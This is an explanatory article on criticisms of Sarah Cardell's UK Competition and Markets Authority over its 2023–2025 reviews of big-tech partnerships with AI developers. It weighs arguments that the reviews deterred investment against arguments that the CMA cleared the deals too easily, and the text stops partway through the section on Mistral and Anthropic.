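# Criticisms of Sarah Cardell's approach to AI competition regulation

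## Sarah Cardell, the CMA and the AI deals it reviewed

Sarah Cardell is the chief executive of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator. Between December 2023 and March 2025 the CMA examined five deals between large technology companies and developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and it blocked none of them. Companies, investors and politicians complained that the scrutiny, along with the CMA's wider conduct, made the UK a worse place to invest, while campaigners complained that the CMA let the largest technology firms tie the leading AI laboratories to themselves. Both complaints depend on what the CMA did in those five cases and on some fairly technical merger law.

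Cardell is a competition lawyer. She was a partner at the law firm Slaughter and May, worked at the energy regulator Ofgem, and joined the CMA in September 2013 as general counsel, its most senior lawyer. She became interim chief executive in 2022 and took the job permanently that December. She was still publishing on the CMA's behalf in late November 2026, when *Update on the CMA's private dentistry market study* (Cardell, 2026) reported that the market does not consistently work well for patients.

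The CMA reviews mergers, investigates markets that seem to work badly and enforces consumer protection law. Its work on dentistry is typical. Its stated end goal, on its *Competition and Markets Authority* home page, is economic growth and household prosperity. AI comes up in several of these roles. When Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in the UK on 24 November 2026, the CMA (2026) responded with a reminder that ordinary consumer law applies to such products. The disputes over Cardell's approach, though, are mostly about mergers.

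### The review of foundation models

The CMA's interest in AI deals grew out of a study of foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The CMA opened the study on 4 May 2023 and published its first report that September. At that point it saw significant competition and innovation in the field, according to *AI Foundation Models*, a summary by the law firm Sidley. The CMA proposed seven principles for the industry, which Linklaters' *Carrot beats stick?* lists as accountability, access, diversity, choice, flexibility, fair dealing and transparency.

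By the following April the list was down to six, without flexibility as a separate item. Cardell, in *Opening remarks at the American Bar Association (ABA) Chair's Showcase*, explained them to an audience of competition lawyers in Washington:

- Access: developers can keep getting the key inputs, which are computing power, data and expertise.
- Diversity: a range of models and types of model survives.
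- Choice: businesses and consumers have enough options to decide how they use the models.
- Fair dealing: firms do not tie or bundle products anti-competitively, or favour their own.
- Transparency: users have the right information about risks and limitations.
- Accountability: developers and the firms that deploy models answer for the outputs.

The principles are not binding, but Hobson, Koponen and Caro, three lawyers at the firm Cooley, advised AI companies to plan around them because the lawyers expected the CMA to judge later cases against them.

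On 11 April 2024, the day of that speech, the CMA also published an update to its report. Developers had released more than 120 foundation models since the previous September, but the CMA was now worried about the firms behind them. *AI Foundation Models* (2024) describes three connected risks. Firms that control inputs such as computing power might withhold them from rivals. Firms that already dominate consumer or business markets, such as search or office software, might steer customers towards their own AI services. Partnerships between the big firms and AI developers might extend the big firms' existing power.

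The CMA had counted over 90 such partnerships and investments involving six companies: Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. The figure includes many kinds of relationships, some without any equity stake, so it measures how connected the industry was rather than how many developers had lost their independence. The CMA accepted that partnerships may be essential to the success of independent developers, but Hobson and colleagues thought it made this concession only in passing and did not explore it.

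Following the update, the CMA promised to step up its use of merger control, partly to find out which partnerships the merger rules cover. It also looked ahead to a Bill that became the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The Act lets the CMA designate a powerful firm as having strategic market status (SMS) in a given digital activity and then set conduct rules for it. Designation requires an investigation but not a merger. The CMA named computing power, mobile ecosystems, search and productivity software as areas it might consider, but stressed that it had not made a decision on any of them.

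### When a deal counts as a merger

The CMA's *Mergers how they are investigated* describes the UK system as voluntary, meaning companies may notify the CMA of a merger before it happens, afterwards or never. The CMA can investigate anyway, but it must first establish that there is a "relevant merger situation" under the Enterprise Act 2002 before assessing the deal's effect on competition. This test has three conditions, and most of the AI cases ended at this stage.

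Two enterprises cease to be distinct when they come under common ownership or control. An enterprise need not be a whole company. Microsoft's deal with the start-up Inflection was an "acqui-hire", in which a buyer hires most of a start-up's staff, often with a licence to its technology, instead of buying the company. In its decision, *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection*, the CMA took the view that a team with relevant know-how may be enough to count as an enterprise, even without other assets.

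Control has three levels. The lowest is material influence, the ability to affect another company's policy without controlling it. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024) lists the usual sources: votes at shareholders' meetings, board seats, or commercial ties such as a supply contract or a loan on which the other company depends. For an AI developer, a contract for computing power could in principle be enough. The CMA would ask whether the contract locks the developer in or restricts how it may sell its own technology. The next level is de facto control, where one company determines the other's policy in practice without owning a majority. The highest is full legal control.

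An increase in a company's level of control over another can count as a merger, which is how Microsoft's 2019 partnership with OpenAI came under review in 2023. But the CMA conceded in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* that no "bright line" separates material influence from de facto control, so companies cannot always tell in advance which of the two a deal involves.

**The deal must be big enough in the UK** to pass at least one size test. Parliament's changes to these tests took effect on 1 January 2025, between the fourth and fifth AI decisions.

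| Test | Until the end of 2024 | From 1 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover | The target's UK turnover exceeds £70 million | The threshold rises to £100 million |
| Share of supply | The parties together supply or acquire at least 25% of some good or service in the UK, and the deal adds to that share | The same, but one of the businesses must also have UK turnover of at least £10 million |
| Hybrid | None | One business has a share of at least 33% and UK turnover above £350 million, and the other has some UK presence |

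The share of supply test is flexible because the CMA can apply it to goods or services "of any description". In the Inflection case, the CMA measured shares by visits to chatbot websites in February 2024. It counted ChatGPT's visits towards Microsoft's share because Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI. This put Microsoft and Inflection's combined share above 25%, of which Inflection contributed between zero and five percentage points.

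The CMA published transitional rules for the change in thresholds alongside its revised guidance. These rules did not affect the Microsoft/OpenAI result in March 2025, because the CMA found no change of control and so did not need to decide whether the deal was big enough to meet the thresholds.

The CMA has four months to refer a completed merger for an in-depth investigation. The period runs from the merger or from when the material facts come out, whichever is later, and the CMA can extend it in some circumstances. Microsoft had first gained influence over OpenAI more than four years before the CMA opened its investigation in December 2023, which helps to explain why the inquiry concentrated on whether that influence had since grown. Private terms can delay the start of this period. The CMA recorded in *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* that the two companies had first signed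 a side letter in October 2022. It learned what rights the letter contained only on 18 April 2024, while looking into Amazon's deal with Anthropic.

Once it has a case, the CMA conducts a short review, called Phase 1, to decide whether there is a realistic prospect of a substantial lessening of competition in the UK. If there is, and the companies offer no adequate remedy, the case goes to Phase 2, an in-depth investigation after which the CMA can block the deal. None of the five AI deals reached Phase 2.

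Phase 1 has a statutory limit of 40 working days, but that period starts only when the CMA declares that it has enough information. The CMA's notice on *Amazon.com, Inc's Parternship with Anthropic PBC* (2024) started the period on 9 August 2024 and set the deadline at 4 October. The CMA had already been asking questions for months. SCL's *CMA seeks views on AI partnerships and other arrangements* (2024) explains that the CMA gathers the information it will need for the formal review during an earlier stage, pre-notification. An invitation to comment is a public sign that this stage is under way. The CMA's invitation on *Amazon.com, Inc's partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), for example, asked outsiders whether the deal was a merger and, if so, how it might affect competition.

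### The five deals

The CMA invited comments on the Microsoft/OpenAI deal in December 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and took him back within days. Microsoft may have played an important part in his return. That review was still open when the CMA published its April 2024 update. Thirteen days after the update, the CMA invited comments on three more deals, and in July it did the same for a fifth.

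| Deal | What it involved | Invitation to comment to decision | Outcome | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft / Mistral AI | €15 million in convertible bonds; Mistral commits to use Microsoft's cloud and offer its models there | 24 April to 17 May 2024 (23 days) | Found not to qualify | No material influence |
| Microsoft / Inflection | Hiring of almost the whole team; non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology | 24 April to 4 September 2024 (19 weeks) | Cleared on the merits at Phase 1 | A merger, but no realistic prospect of a substantial lessening of competition |
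| Amazon / Anthropic | $4 billion investment; non-exclusive cloud, chip and distribution arrangements | 24 April to 27 September 2024 (22 weeks) | Found not to qualify | Too small in the UK on both turnover and share of supply |
| Alphabet / Anthropic | Non-voting shares and convertible loans; non-exclusive cloud and distribution arrangements | 30 July to 19 November 2024 (16 weeks) | Found not to qualify | No material influence |
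| Microsoft / OpenAI | Over $13 billion invested since 2019; cloud supply; licence to OpenAI's technology | 8 December 2023 to 5 March 2025 (almost 15 months) | Found not to qualify | No increase from material influence to de facto control |

In the fourth column, "Found not to qualify" means that the CMA had no power to rule on the deal, not that it examined the effect on competition and was satisfied. News reports often blurred this distinction. ABC News' *Amazon's $4 billion partnership with AI startup Anthropic gets UK competition clearance* described the regulator as "clearing" the partnership and explained in the same sentence that the deal had not qualified for further scrutiny. The CMA's notice, *Amazon/Anthropic FNTQ* (2024), states that the deal did not qualify but does not describe it as cleared.

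Of the five deals, the CMA reached a verdict about competition only on Inflection. It decided the other four on jurisdiction, and in the Microsoft/OpenAI decision it expressly warned readers not to take a lack of jurisdiction as a finding that the partnership raised no concerns. The four decisions leave different questions open. In *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC*, the CMA never decided whether Amazon had material influence, because the deal failed the size tests regardless. In the Alphabet case, it found no material influence and left the share of supply undecided, although Anthropic's UK turnover was again below £70 million.

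Critics who say the CMA was too lenient on these deals therefore have to show either that it interpreted its jurisdiction too narrowly or that Parliament wrote the rules too narrowly. The CMA has not prohibited any AI deal, so critics who say it deterred investors must rely on the burden of the review process and the uncertainty it created.

The official start dates are a poor guide to how long the CMA's reviews took. Its case pages for *Microsoft / Mistral AI partnership merger inquiry* (2024) and *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) each give a formal launch one day before the decision. The formal stage lasted longer in the other cases, at 50 days in the *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024), 49 for Amazon and 26 in the *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024). The table counts from the invitation to comment, which is more realistic but can still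 miss the start of a review. The CMA first asked Microsoft for information about Mistral on 29 February 2024, three days after the companies announced the partnership. Counted from that request, the review took 11 weeks, compared with 23 days from the invitation to comment.

The Microsoft/OpenAI inquiry is the outlier by any measure. Macfarlanes' *Open and shut lessons from the CMA's Microsoft OpenAI merger inquiry* found the reason for the delay unclear when the CMA announced its decision. The full text of the decision, published six weeks later, showed that officials had gone through large volumes of internal documents while the companies kept changing the terms of the partnership.

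It is hard to say how much of this is Cardell's personal doing. Joel Bamford, then the CMA's executive director for mergers, signed the Mistral decision. Cardell's role in the surrounding policy is clearer. She announced in Washington that the CMA was stepping up its use of merger control, and she has since led a reform programme that the CMA calls the "4Ps", for pace, predictability, proportionality and process.

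The rules in the table of tests therefore differ slightly from those a company would face today. Ashurst reports that the CMA added the 4Ps to its merger guidance on 28 October 2025. Cleary Gottlieb's *UK competition update 2025 in review and outlook for 2026* describes a target of 40 working days for pre-notification, the stage that took up almost all of the Microsoft/OpenAI case. In the draft of that guidance, the CMA also committed to tying the share of supply test to the goods or services that raise the possible competition concern, which leaves it less room to describe goods or services inventively.

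The hybrid test has the opposite effect. Privacy World's *CMA guidance Alert* (2025) notes that the test can apply to mergers of every type, including those between companies that do not compete. A company as large as Amazon needs only a one-third share of some UK supply to meet the main condition by itself, however little the AI developer earns in Britain. A deal like Amazon's with Anthropic might well meet the size tests now, and the CMA would then have to decide whether the investor had material influence over the developer, a question it was able to avoid in 2024.

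## The argument that CMA scrutiny discouraged investment in the UK

Microsoft and Amazon objected to the AI reviews in April 2024, as soon as the CMA asked for comments on their deals. They thought the CMA had no reason to review such deals. Investors and politicians complained more broadly that the CMA was discouraging investment in Britain, and they based this mostly on cases unrelated to AI partnerships.

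### The companies' objections

Microsoft told reporters that hiring talent and making a "fractional investment" in a start-up are common business practices that promote competition and "are not the same as a merger". Amazon called it "unprecedented for the CMA to review a collaboration of this type". In its statement, which the Cyprus Mail carried alongside Microsoft's, Amazon said that its investment in Anthropic was limited, that it had no director or observer on Anthropic's board, and that Anthropic still ran its models on several companies' clouds. Tech Monitor (2024) reported that when the formal investigation opened in August, Amazon told Reuters the deal did not meet the CMA's threshold for review.

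Microsoft and Amazon both wanted the CMA to drop its reviews, and both were partly right. The CMA agreed that Microsoft's small investment in Mistral was not a merger, and Amazon's deal fell below the size tests. But the CMA rejected Microsoft's argument about hiring when it treated the Inflection deal as a merger. Calling the reviews "unprecedented" was also an exaggeration, because the CMA had been looking at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI since the previous December.

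The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade body whose members include Amazon, made the fuller economic case in *Amazon's partnership with Anthropic should not trigger UK merger scrutiny* (2024). It warned of "false positives", where a regulator hinders a deal that would have helped competition. Amazon's money might make Anthropic a stronger rival to the other model developers.

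CCIA then considered two ways the market could develop. If it stays competitive, a company that exploits its position will attract new rivals, so blocking a partnership achieves little. If it "tips" towards one or a few firms, the CMA can use its new digital markets powers against them, and merger control could not have prevented the tipping because several large integrated firms are already in the market. CCIA concluded that obstructing the deal was the bigger risk in both cases. The argument depends on later regulation working about as well as early prevention, but CCIA accepted that a tipped market would be harder to manage.

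CCIA also said that delay would reduce the money immediately available to Anthropic, and that AI companies generally would find fewer investors willing to back them. The claim about Anthropic does not fit the facts, because Amazon had paid $1.25 billion in September 2023 and the remaining $2.75 billion in March 2024, a month before the CMA invited comments. The review could not have held up that money, but it could still have affected the next investor's decision.

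### The exit argument

Venture capital funds buy shares in young companies and make their money when they sell those shares, which they call an exit. The argument that merger control discourages them has four steps:

1. A fund typically holds its shares for five to ten years, so before it invests it needs some idea of who might buy them.
2. The buyer is usually another company. Phillips and Zhdanov (2018), in *Venture Capital Investments and Merger and Acquisition Activity around the World*, counted about 77% of exits as sales to other companies and 14% as stock market listings.
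3. The buyers with the most money are often large multinationals. If investors cannot tell whether a regulator will allow such a sale, or how long it will take to decide, they expect a lower return.
4. Expecting less, they fund fewer start-ups, or they look for start-ups in other countries.

A made-up example illustrates how large the effect might be. Suppose a fund sees a one-in-five chance of selling a start-up for £100 million, which gives the sale an expected value of £20 million. If the fund thinks regulators would block one in ten such sales, and nobody else would buy, the expected value falls to £18 million. If another buyer would pay £70 million, it falls only to £19.4 million. The argument is therefore strongest where a few very large companies are the only realistic buyers, which may well be true of start-ups that develop expensive AI models.

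*Compete Overhaul*, a 2026 article from The Entrepreneurs Network, a think tank that campaigns for founders, argues that investors care about predictability and will hold back if they cannot foresee how the regulator will act. By this reasoning, the CMA could discourage investment without blocking anything, so it is not enough for its defenders to reply that it blocked none of the AI deals.

The British Private Equity and Venture Capital Association (BVCA), since renamed UK Private Capital, made this argument to the CMA and the government in early 2025. Its members buy and sell companies, so they would benefit from lighter merger control whether or not the rest of the country did. In its January response to the CMA's draft annual plan, the BVCA (2025) complained that the CMA often spends weeks asking about a deal before deciding that it has no further questions. The BVCA argued that this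 is long enough to put an investment in doubt when a start-up has no revenue yet and needs cash immediately.

In its March response to the government's plans for the CMA, the BVCA (2025) added that the CMA might still call in the deal later. It said investors in some fields, including AI, could not work out a start-up's likely route to exit because the CMA was reluctant to explain how it would define the market.

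Some of what the BVCA reported was perception, including a growing belief that any company with UK turnover above £350 million could have any UK acquisition called in. This exaggerates the new hybrid test, which also requires the company to have a one-third share of some UK supply, but the belief may still deter investors. The BVCA also praised the CMA for talking to investors more. In January it wrote of a perception that the CMA was "anti-growth", but by March it had softened this to "not focused on growth".

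Law firms and economic consultancies also have an interest in the debate. Reilly, Sokol and Toniatti (2022) made a similar argument about exits on an Oxford law blog, warning that proposed changes to merger policy in the UK and elsewhere would raise costs and lengthen reviews. Reilly and Toniatti worked for the consultancy Analysis Group, and Sokol, a professor, advised the law firm White & Case.

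### Microsoft/Activision and the politicians

Much of the political anger goes back to April 2023, when an independent panel at the CMA blocked Microsoft's $68.7 billion purchase of Activision Blizzard, the developer of the computer game Call of Duty. Microsoft already led the market in cloud gaming, in which players stream games from remote servers, and the panel thought owning Activision's games would let the company shut out rival services.

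Microsoft offered to license the games to rivals for ten years. The panel refused, and Cardell told MPs the following month that it had done so because the licences would have fixed the terms of trade in a market that was only just forming (Business and Trade Committee, *The work of the Competition and Markets Authority*, 2023). The European Commission shared the CMA's concern about competition but accepted the licences, while the US regulator was suing to stop the deal.

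Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called the decision "bad for Britain" and the company's "darkest day" in its four decades in the country, according to The Guardian's *'We must avoid a chilling effect'* (2025). The deal went through that October, after Microsoft agreed that the French company Ubisoft would get the cloud gaming rights outside Europe.

After the CMA blocked Microsoft's acquisition of Activision, Jeremy Hunt, then the chancellor, defended the independence of the UK's regulators. According to PC Gamer's *UK chancellor wags his finger at CMA after Activision acquisition block*, he said companies like Microsoft and Google wanted to invest in the UK partly because politicians did not control its regulators. He then said that regulators should "understand their wider responsibilities for economic growth".

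Bim Afolami, a Conservative MP, chaired a group campaigning for regulatory reform. The Cato Institute, an American free-market think tank, quoted him as saying that the top complaint he heard from major international businesses was about the behaviour of regulators, ahead of tax. At the hearing, he pressed Cardell on whether she considered the UK's reputation when making decisions. She answered that the CMA decides individual cases on their merits but considers reputation when setting its strategy. She also thought strong competition helped the UK's reputation.

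Marcus Bokkerink, the CMA's chair, rejected the premise, saying that businesses know the difference between investing in a new company and buying an established one. That distinction works well for Activision but less well for the AI partnerships that the CMA began reviewing seven months later, in which Amazon, Google and Microsoft were mostly investing in young companies.

The Centre for European Reform's *The UK's competition authority is ready to regulate big tech* argued that the Activision decision should reassure politicians, because the CMA was protecting dynamic markets and relied less on intrusive rules than the EU did.

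The Labour government that took office in 2024 was harsher on regulators than Hunt had been. In October, Keir Starmer, then the prime minister, told global business leaders that regulators were "needlessly holding back the investment we need to take our country forward". In January 2025 the government summoned regulators to Downing Street to explain how they would support growth. Days later it removed Bokkerink and replaced him with Doug Gurr, the former head of Amazon in the UK.

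Ministers published a draft strategic steer, a formal but non-binding statement of the government's priorities for the CMA, in February. According to City AM's *Growth mandate won’t harm consumers, says competition watchdog*, ministers demanded in the draft that the CMA "clearly and unambiguously reflect" the need to make the UK more attractive to international investors. They also told the CMA to concentrate on harm to UK consumers and businesses and to avoid overreaching into global deals. In *New CMA proposals to drive growth, investment and business confidence*, Cardell (2025) endorsed the draft on the day it came out. The government issued the final version in May.

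These political complaints were largely about the CMA's general record. Hunt and Afolami spoke before the CMA had opened any of the five AI cases, and Starmer rebuked regulators as a group. The steer's warning about global deals was relevant to AI, however, because all five deals were between foreign companies. Complaints about the AI reviews themselves came from the companies and CCIA, while the BVCA was concerned with the whole merger regime and mentioned AI as one of several sectors.

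### Surveys and studies of investment

The most specific estimate of lost investment is from 2021, before Cardell became chief executive and before the AI reviews. Coadec, a start-up lobby group now called the Startup Coalition, surveyed about 50 venture capital firms. Half said they would significantly reduce their investment in UK start-ups if takeover rules became tougher, and another 23% said they would stop completely, according to Growth Business' *Half of VCs will slash investment if Government clamps down on takeovers*. Coadec projected a £2.2 billion fall in venture funding.

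The survey was about a proposal to change the standard for blocking digital mergers. The CMA normally has to show that a merger is more likely than not to harm competition before it can block it. City AM's *Over half of UK tech investors ready to pull capital* explains that the proposal would have lowered this to a "realistic prospect" of harm for digital deals, the test the CMA already applies at Phase 1. Cardell told MPs in 2023 that the standard was still "more likely than not". The survey therefore records what a few dozen firms, with money at stake, predicted they would do under a different rule, and it cannot be used to measure the effect of Cardell's CMA.

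The CMA replied at the time that it had blocked fewer than 2% of the deals it initially looked at in the previous year. This does not really address the concerns of investors, who also worry about delay and uncertainty.

Academic research gives the exit argument some support. In *Venture Capital Investments, Merger Activity, and Competition Laws around the World*, Phillips and Zhdanov (2024) studied 45 countries from 1985 to 2018 and found that venture investment tends to rise after a period of many mergers and is lower in countries with stricter merger competition laws. The second finding is a correlation, and countries with strict merger laws may differ in other ways that affect investors.

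In their 2018 working paper, they tried harder to separate cause from coincidence, because a technology boom can increase mergers and venture funding at the same time. They compared countries that had passed laws making takeovers easier with countries that had not, and found that venture activity grew about 40–50% more in the countries with the new laws. But takeover laws mostly concern how a buyer wins control of a company from its shareholders and managers, not whether a competition regulator reviews the deal, so the 40–50% figure is not an estimate of the CMA's effect on investment in Britain.

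*The Signaling Value of Technology Venture Acquisitions* (Jin, Leccese and Wagman, 2025) also found a link between acquisitions and venture funding. It compared American start-ups acquired between 2014 and 2016 with similar start-ups that stayed independent. Venture funding increased in the business areas around the acquired ones.

Other evidence suggests that antitrust enforcement can encourage investment. In 2013 the US Department of Justice closed four of the seven field offices of its Antitrust Division, and Wentian Zhang compared start-ups near the closed offices with start-ups near the ones that stayed open. Over the next five years, annual venture investment per start-up fell by about 17% where the offices had closed, and the number of new venture-backed start-ups fell by about 10%. The effect was largest in concentrated industries, and Zhang found no significant effect in competitive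 ones. Zhang suggests that investors hold back when a dominant company can drive a start-up out of business, for instance by selling below cost, without anyone stepping in.

These findings are compatible, because an investor wants a rich buyer at the end and also wants the start-up to survive until then. Zhang studied antitrust enforcement in general, which covers much more than mergers, so the results do not show that reviewing more mergers would increase investment. None of these studies measured the effect of what the AI companies complained about, a long review of a minority investment that ends without a prohibition.

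In *Investment and competition over the business lifecycle* (2025), the CMA's own economists reviewed over 200 studies and accepted much of the exit argument, even though it runs against the CMA's interest in this debate. They found that the prospect of a sale can encourage people to start and fund companies, and that unclear or burdensome regulation can discourage venture investors. They also reported that "killer acquisitions", in which a company buys a potential rival to shut it down, tend to reduce investment. Most of the data came from the United States, and they noted that there were few UK studies.

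### What happened to AI investment in the UK

Investment in British AI companies grew strongly during Cardell's tenure. The 2023 and 2024 entries below come from the government's annual study of the sector, reported in insideHPC's *UK AI Sector Sets £2.9B Investment Record in 2024* (2025). The rest come from analyses by HSBC Innovation Banking and the data company Dealroom, reported in UKTN's *AI drives record share of UK venture capital investment* (2025), Greenberg's *UK VC Investment Rebounds in 2025*, and UKTN's *Record AI investment drives strongest UK startup funding since 2022* (2026).

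| Period | Investment in UK AI companies | Venture capital in all UK sectors |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Below the 2022 peak | |
| 2024 | £2.9 billion, a record | |
| First half of 2025 | $2.4 billion, a record 30% share of the total | |
| All of 2025 | "A surge", no total given | $23.6 billion, up 35% on 2024 |
| First half of 2026 | A record, no total given | $17 billion, up 102% on the first half of 2025 |

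The two sets of figures measure different things, so they do not form a single series. Totals depend heavily on definitions. UK Private Capital's *Venture Capital in the UK 2026* (2026) puts venture investment for 2025 at £8 billion, less than half of Dealroom's total. A few large deals can also change the totals. The AI drug company Isomorphic Labs raised £440.8 million in one round in early 2025, about a quarter of all investment in UK AI start-ups in the first half of that year.

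Still, the direction is clear enough to rule out the strongest version of the complaint, that investors abandoned British AI. Investment reached a record in 2024, a year in which the CMA had each of the five AI deals under review at some point.

The totals cannot rule out a smaller effect. If fear of the CMA had driven away £600 million of a potential £3.5 billion investment in British AI companies in 2024, the total would still have been a record £2.9 billion. AI investment was booming around the world, which can easily hide a loss of that size.

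The timing of investment does not show whether CMA scrutiny discouraged it either. Total UK venture funding rose in 2025 for the first time in four years, while the government was putting pressure on the CMA and Cardell was reforming it. A critic could say that investors returned because the CMA had eased its scrutiny, but UK venture funding for AI had already reached a record in 2024. Testing the argument would require comparing British start-ups that were likely to sell to a large technology company with similar ones that were not, before and after the reviews began, or comparing Britain with a country where the regulator had done nothing.

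The AI cases offer little direct evidence of harm to British investment. The five deals involved four developers: Mistral, which is French, and Inflection, Anthropic and OpenAI, which are American. No British start-up stood to receive money from these deals, and since the CMA blocked none of them, no developer lost its investor. Any harm to British investment must have been indirect. A fund deciding whether to back a British AI company might have seen how long the OpenAI case took and worried about a similar delay when it came to sell its stake. Or a large technology company might have decided that a British partner was not worth the scrutiny.

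The much quicker Mistral case could equally have reassured a fund. But the fund could not count on a deal falling below the size tests, as Amazon's partnership with Anthropic did, because a successful British developer would probably have more of its sales in the UK.

### Cardell's reply

By September 2025, Cardell had accepted much of the investors' reasoning. In *Harnessing competition to drive investment*, Cardell (2025) told the BVCA's conference that "delay chills investment" and can cause promising start-ups to run out of money. She said that even perceptions of how the CMA might act could affect the UK's appeal to investors.

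She had answered the charge more directly in February, in her interview with The Guardian, five days after the draft steer came out. She denied that the CMA had been a brake on economic growth, but said it needed to make sure that "perceptions of the regime haven't created a chilling effect" and had not damaged the confidence of businesses and investors. She did not concede that any investment had been lost. But she took seriously the part of the exit argument that is hardest to disprove, because investors who expect trouble from the CMA may stay away even if they would not have faced any.

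Cardell could not say definitely whether the CMA would intervene again in a deal like Microsoft/Activision. She said the CMA would no longer assume that it needed "a seat at the table" for every global deal, but would not start allowing anti-competitive mergers.

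## The argument that the CMA cleared the AI partnerships too easily

Microsoft and Amazon told the CMA to leave their deals alone, while campaigners asked it to go much further. In May 2024 the British technology campaign group Foxglove, the Open Markets Institute, Article 19 and three other organisations responded to the CMA's call for comments on the Inflection, Mistral and Amazon/Anthropic deals. In *CMA’s invitation to comment on AI partnerships and other arrangements* (Article 19, 2024), they asked the CMA to take all three deals to a full Phase 1 investigation and to unwind any that turned out to be anti-competitive.

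### The campaigners' case

The groups thought large technology companies had designed these deals to gain control of promising start-ups without attracting a merger review. They quoted a partner at Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm with a stake in Anthropic, who called the Inflection deal the new way for the biggest technology companies to make acquisitions.

They also cited emails from June 2019 that came out in the US government's monopoly case against Google. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had written that the company was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, replied that this was why he wanted to invest in OpenAI. The groups saw a company buying its way out of a competitive failure. But the emails also fit Microsoft's account, because a company that is years behind may need a partner to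 compete.

The groups argued that a large company could influence a developer without owning many of its shares. A developer that trains its models on one company's cloud finds it expensive to move, so even a non-exclusive contract can keep it there in practice. Anthropic had made Amazon its "primary" cloud provider, had apparently agreed to use Amazon's own chips, and had promised Amazon's cloud customers early access to some features of its models. The groups feared this would discourage Anthropic from competing with Amazon and shut out rival chipmakers. They were also suspicious of Mistral, which had concentrated on open models that outsiders can use and adapt, but released a closed model on the day it announced its deal with Microsoft.

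The groups wanted the CMA to consider the deals together as well as individually, since several small deals could leave a few companies in control of everything from chips to chatbots. They also criticised the CMA's voluntary principles for AI. They thought that urging dominant companies to follow these principles was like asking them to give up the monopolistic behaviour of the past 20 years.

As a model of stronger action, they cited the 1956 settlement between AT&T and the US Justice Department, which kept the telephone monopoly out of computing and made it license more than 7,000 patents free of charge. They also cited research which found that patenting in the affected fields rose 25% over the next five years, compared with similar fields. This is decent evidence that such a remedy can work. But AT&T was an established monopoly, and in 2024 no company had a monopoly in foundation models.

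Some academics had made similar points. Article 19 and its partners quoted Jacob Schaal and Tekla Emborg, who had called the Inflection deal "essentially a killer acquisition without any formal acquisition" on a legal blog. They also noted that the economist Jason Furman had referred to Microsoft and OpenAI when he told MPs in June 2023 that the CMA needed its new digital markets powers.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

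Microsoft acknowledged during the inquiry that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. But the deadline for reviewing its acquisition of that influence had passed years earlier, so the CMA could act only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control.

OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had even material influence. In September 2024 it gave the CMA a different account, describing Microsoft's position in five critical inputs and giving examples of how Microsoft had used that position. The CMA removed the details from the published decision because they were commercially confidential.

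The CMA opened the case because of Sam Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023. It found that OpenAI's board had not consulted Microsoft about the dismissal and had told it less than an hour before the announcement. Two days later Microsoft hired Altman to run a new research laboratory, then offered jobs to any OpenAI staff who wanted to follow him. The CMA accepted that he might not have returned without this support. But most of OpenAI's staff had also threatened to resign, and Microsoft had only an indirect say, through Altman, in who joined the new board. The CMA concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events".

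Microsoft had few formal rights over OpenAI. Its earlier agreements had let it appoint a director to the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent, but it never did, and the 2023 agreement dropped the right. It gained a non-voting observer on that board in December 2023 and gave this up in July 2024. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia, which made it less dependent on Microsoft's money.

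The evidence on computing power was worse for Microsoft. Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive supplier, and the CMA found that this gave it a way to put significant pressure on OpenAI. The arrangement had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its products and to work with companies that used other clouds. In January 2025, the two companies changed the contract. Microsoft kept only a right of first refusal over most new capacity and let OpenAI build more with other partners. This allowed Stargate, a venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX that planned to spend an initial $100 billion on data centres and other AI infrastructure for OpenAI. Microsoft remained the only supplier for OpenAI's API, the service through which other businesses build on its models.

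Microsoft also had an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology, although OpenAI could still use that technology itself. In early 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. But OpenAI made a deal with Apple and launched a business version of ChatGPT that Microsoft said was aimed directly at its own customers.

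The CMA decided that Microsoft had a "high degree of material influence" over OpenAI, but that Microsoft could not determine what OpenAI did. It relied on cases where OpenAI had gone against Microsoft's interests by getting computing power, investment and commercial partners elsewhere. This is a reasonable reading, since a company that controls another would not normally let it do all three.

Critics still have a good argument about the standard of proof. At this stage the CMA needs to believe only that a merger situation "is or may be" present. It had found a high degree of influence and conceded that no bright line separates influence from control, so it could arguably have said that control might exist and gone on to examine competition. Outsiders cannot easily tell how close the case was, because so much of the evidence is confidential.

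Rosa Curling, co-executive director of Foxglove, said that technology companies had persuaded the prime minister to "defang our competition regulator", according to the BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe*. She pointed out that the CMA had sat on the Microsoft-OpenAI decision for over a year and then reached it within weeks of a former Amazon executive becoming its chair.

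OpenAI's computing contract and the CMA's chair changed in the same month, so either change could explain why the case ended when it did. The CMA had closed the other four cases under the previous chair. Political pressure may have affected how willing officials were to pursue a borderline case, but the CMA's 2024 decisions suggest that it was already interpreting its powers cautiously.

### Mistral and Anthropic

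The CMA accepted the campaigners' view that a cloud or distribution contract could give a large company material influence over a developer, but disagreed with them about whether these particular contracts did.

Microsoft's investment in Mistral would have converted into less than 1% of Mistral's shares, and Microsoft's cloud supplied a fairly modest share of Mistral's contracted computing power. Mistral also offered its models through Amazon and other companies. These facts make the CMA's conclusion hard to fault, though the CMA did not examine whether Microsoft had prompted Mistral's move to a closed model.

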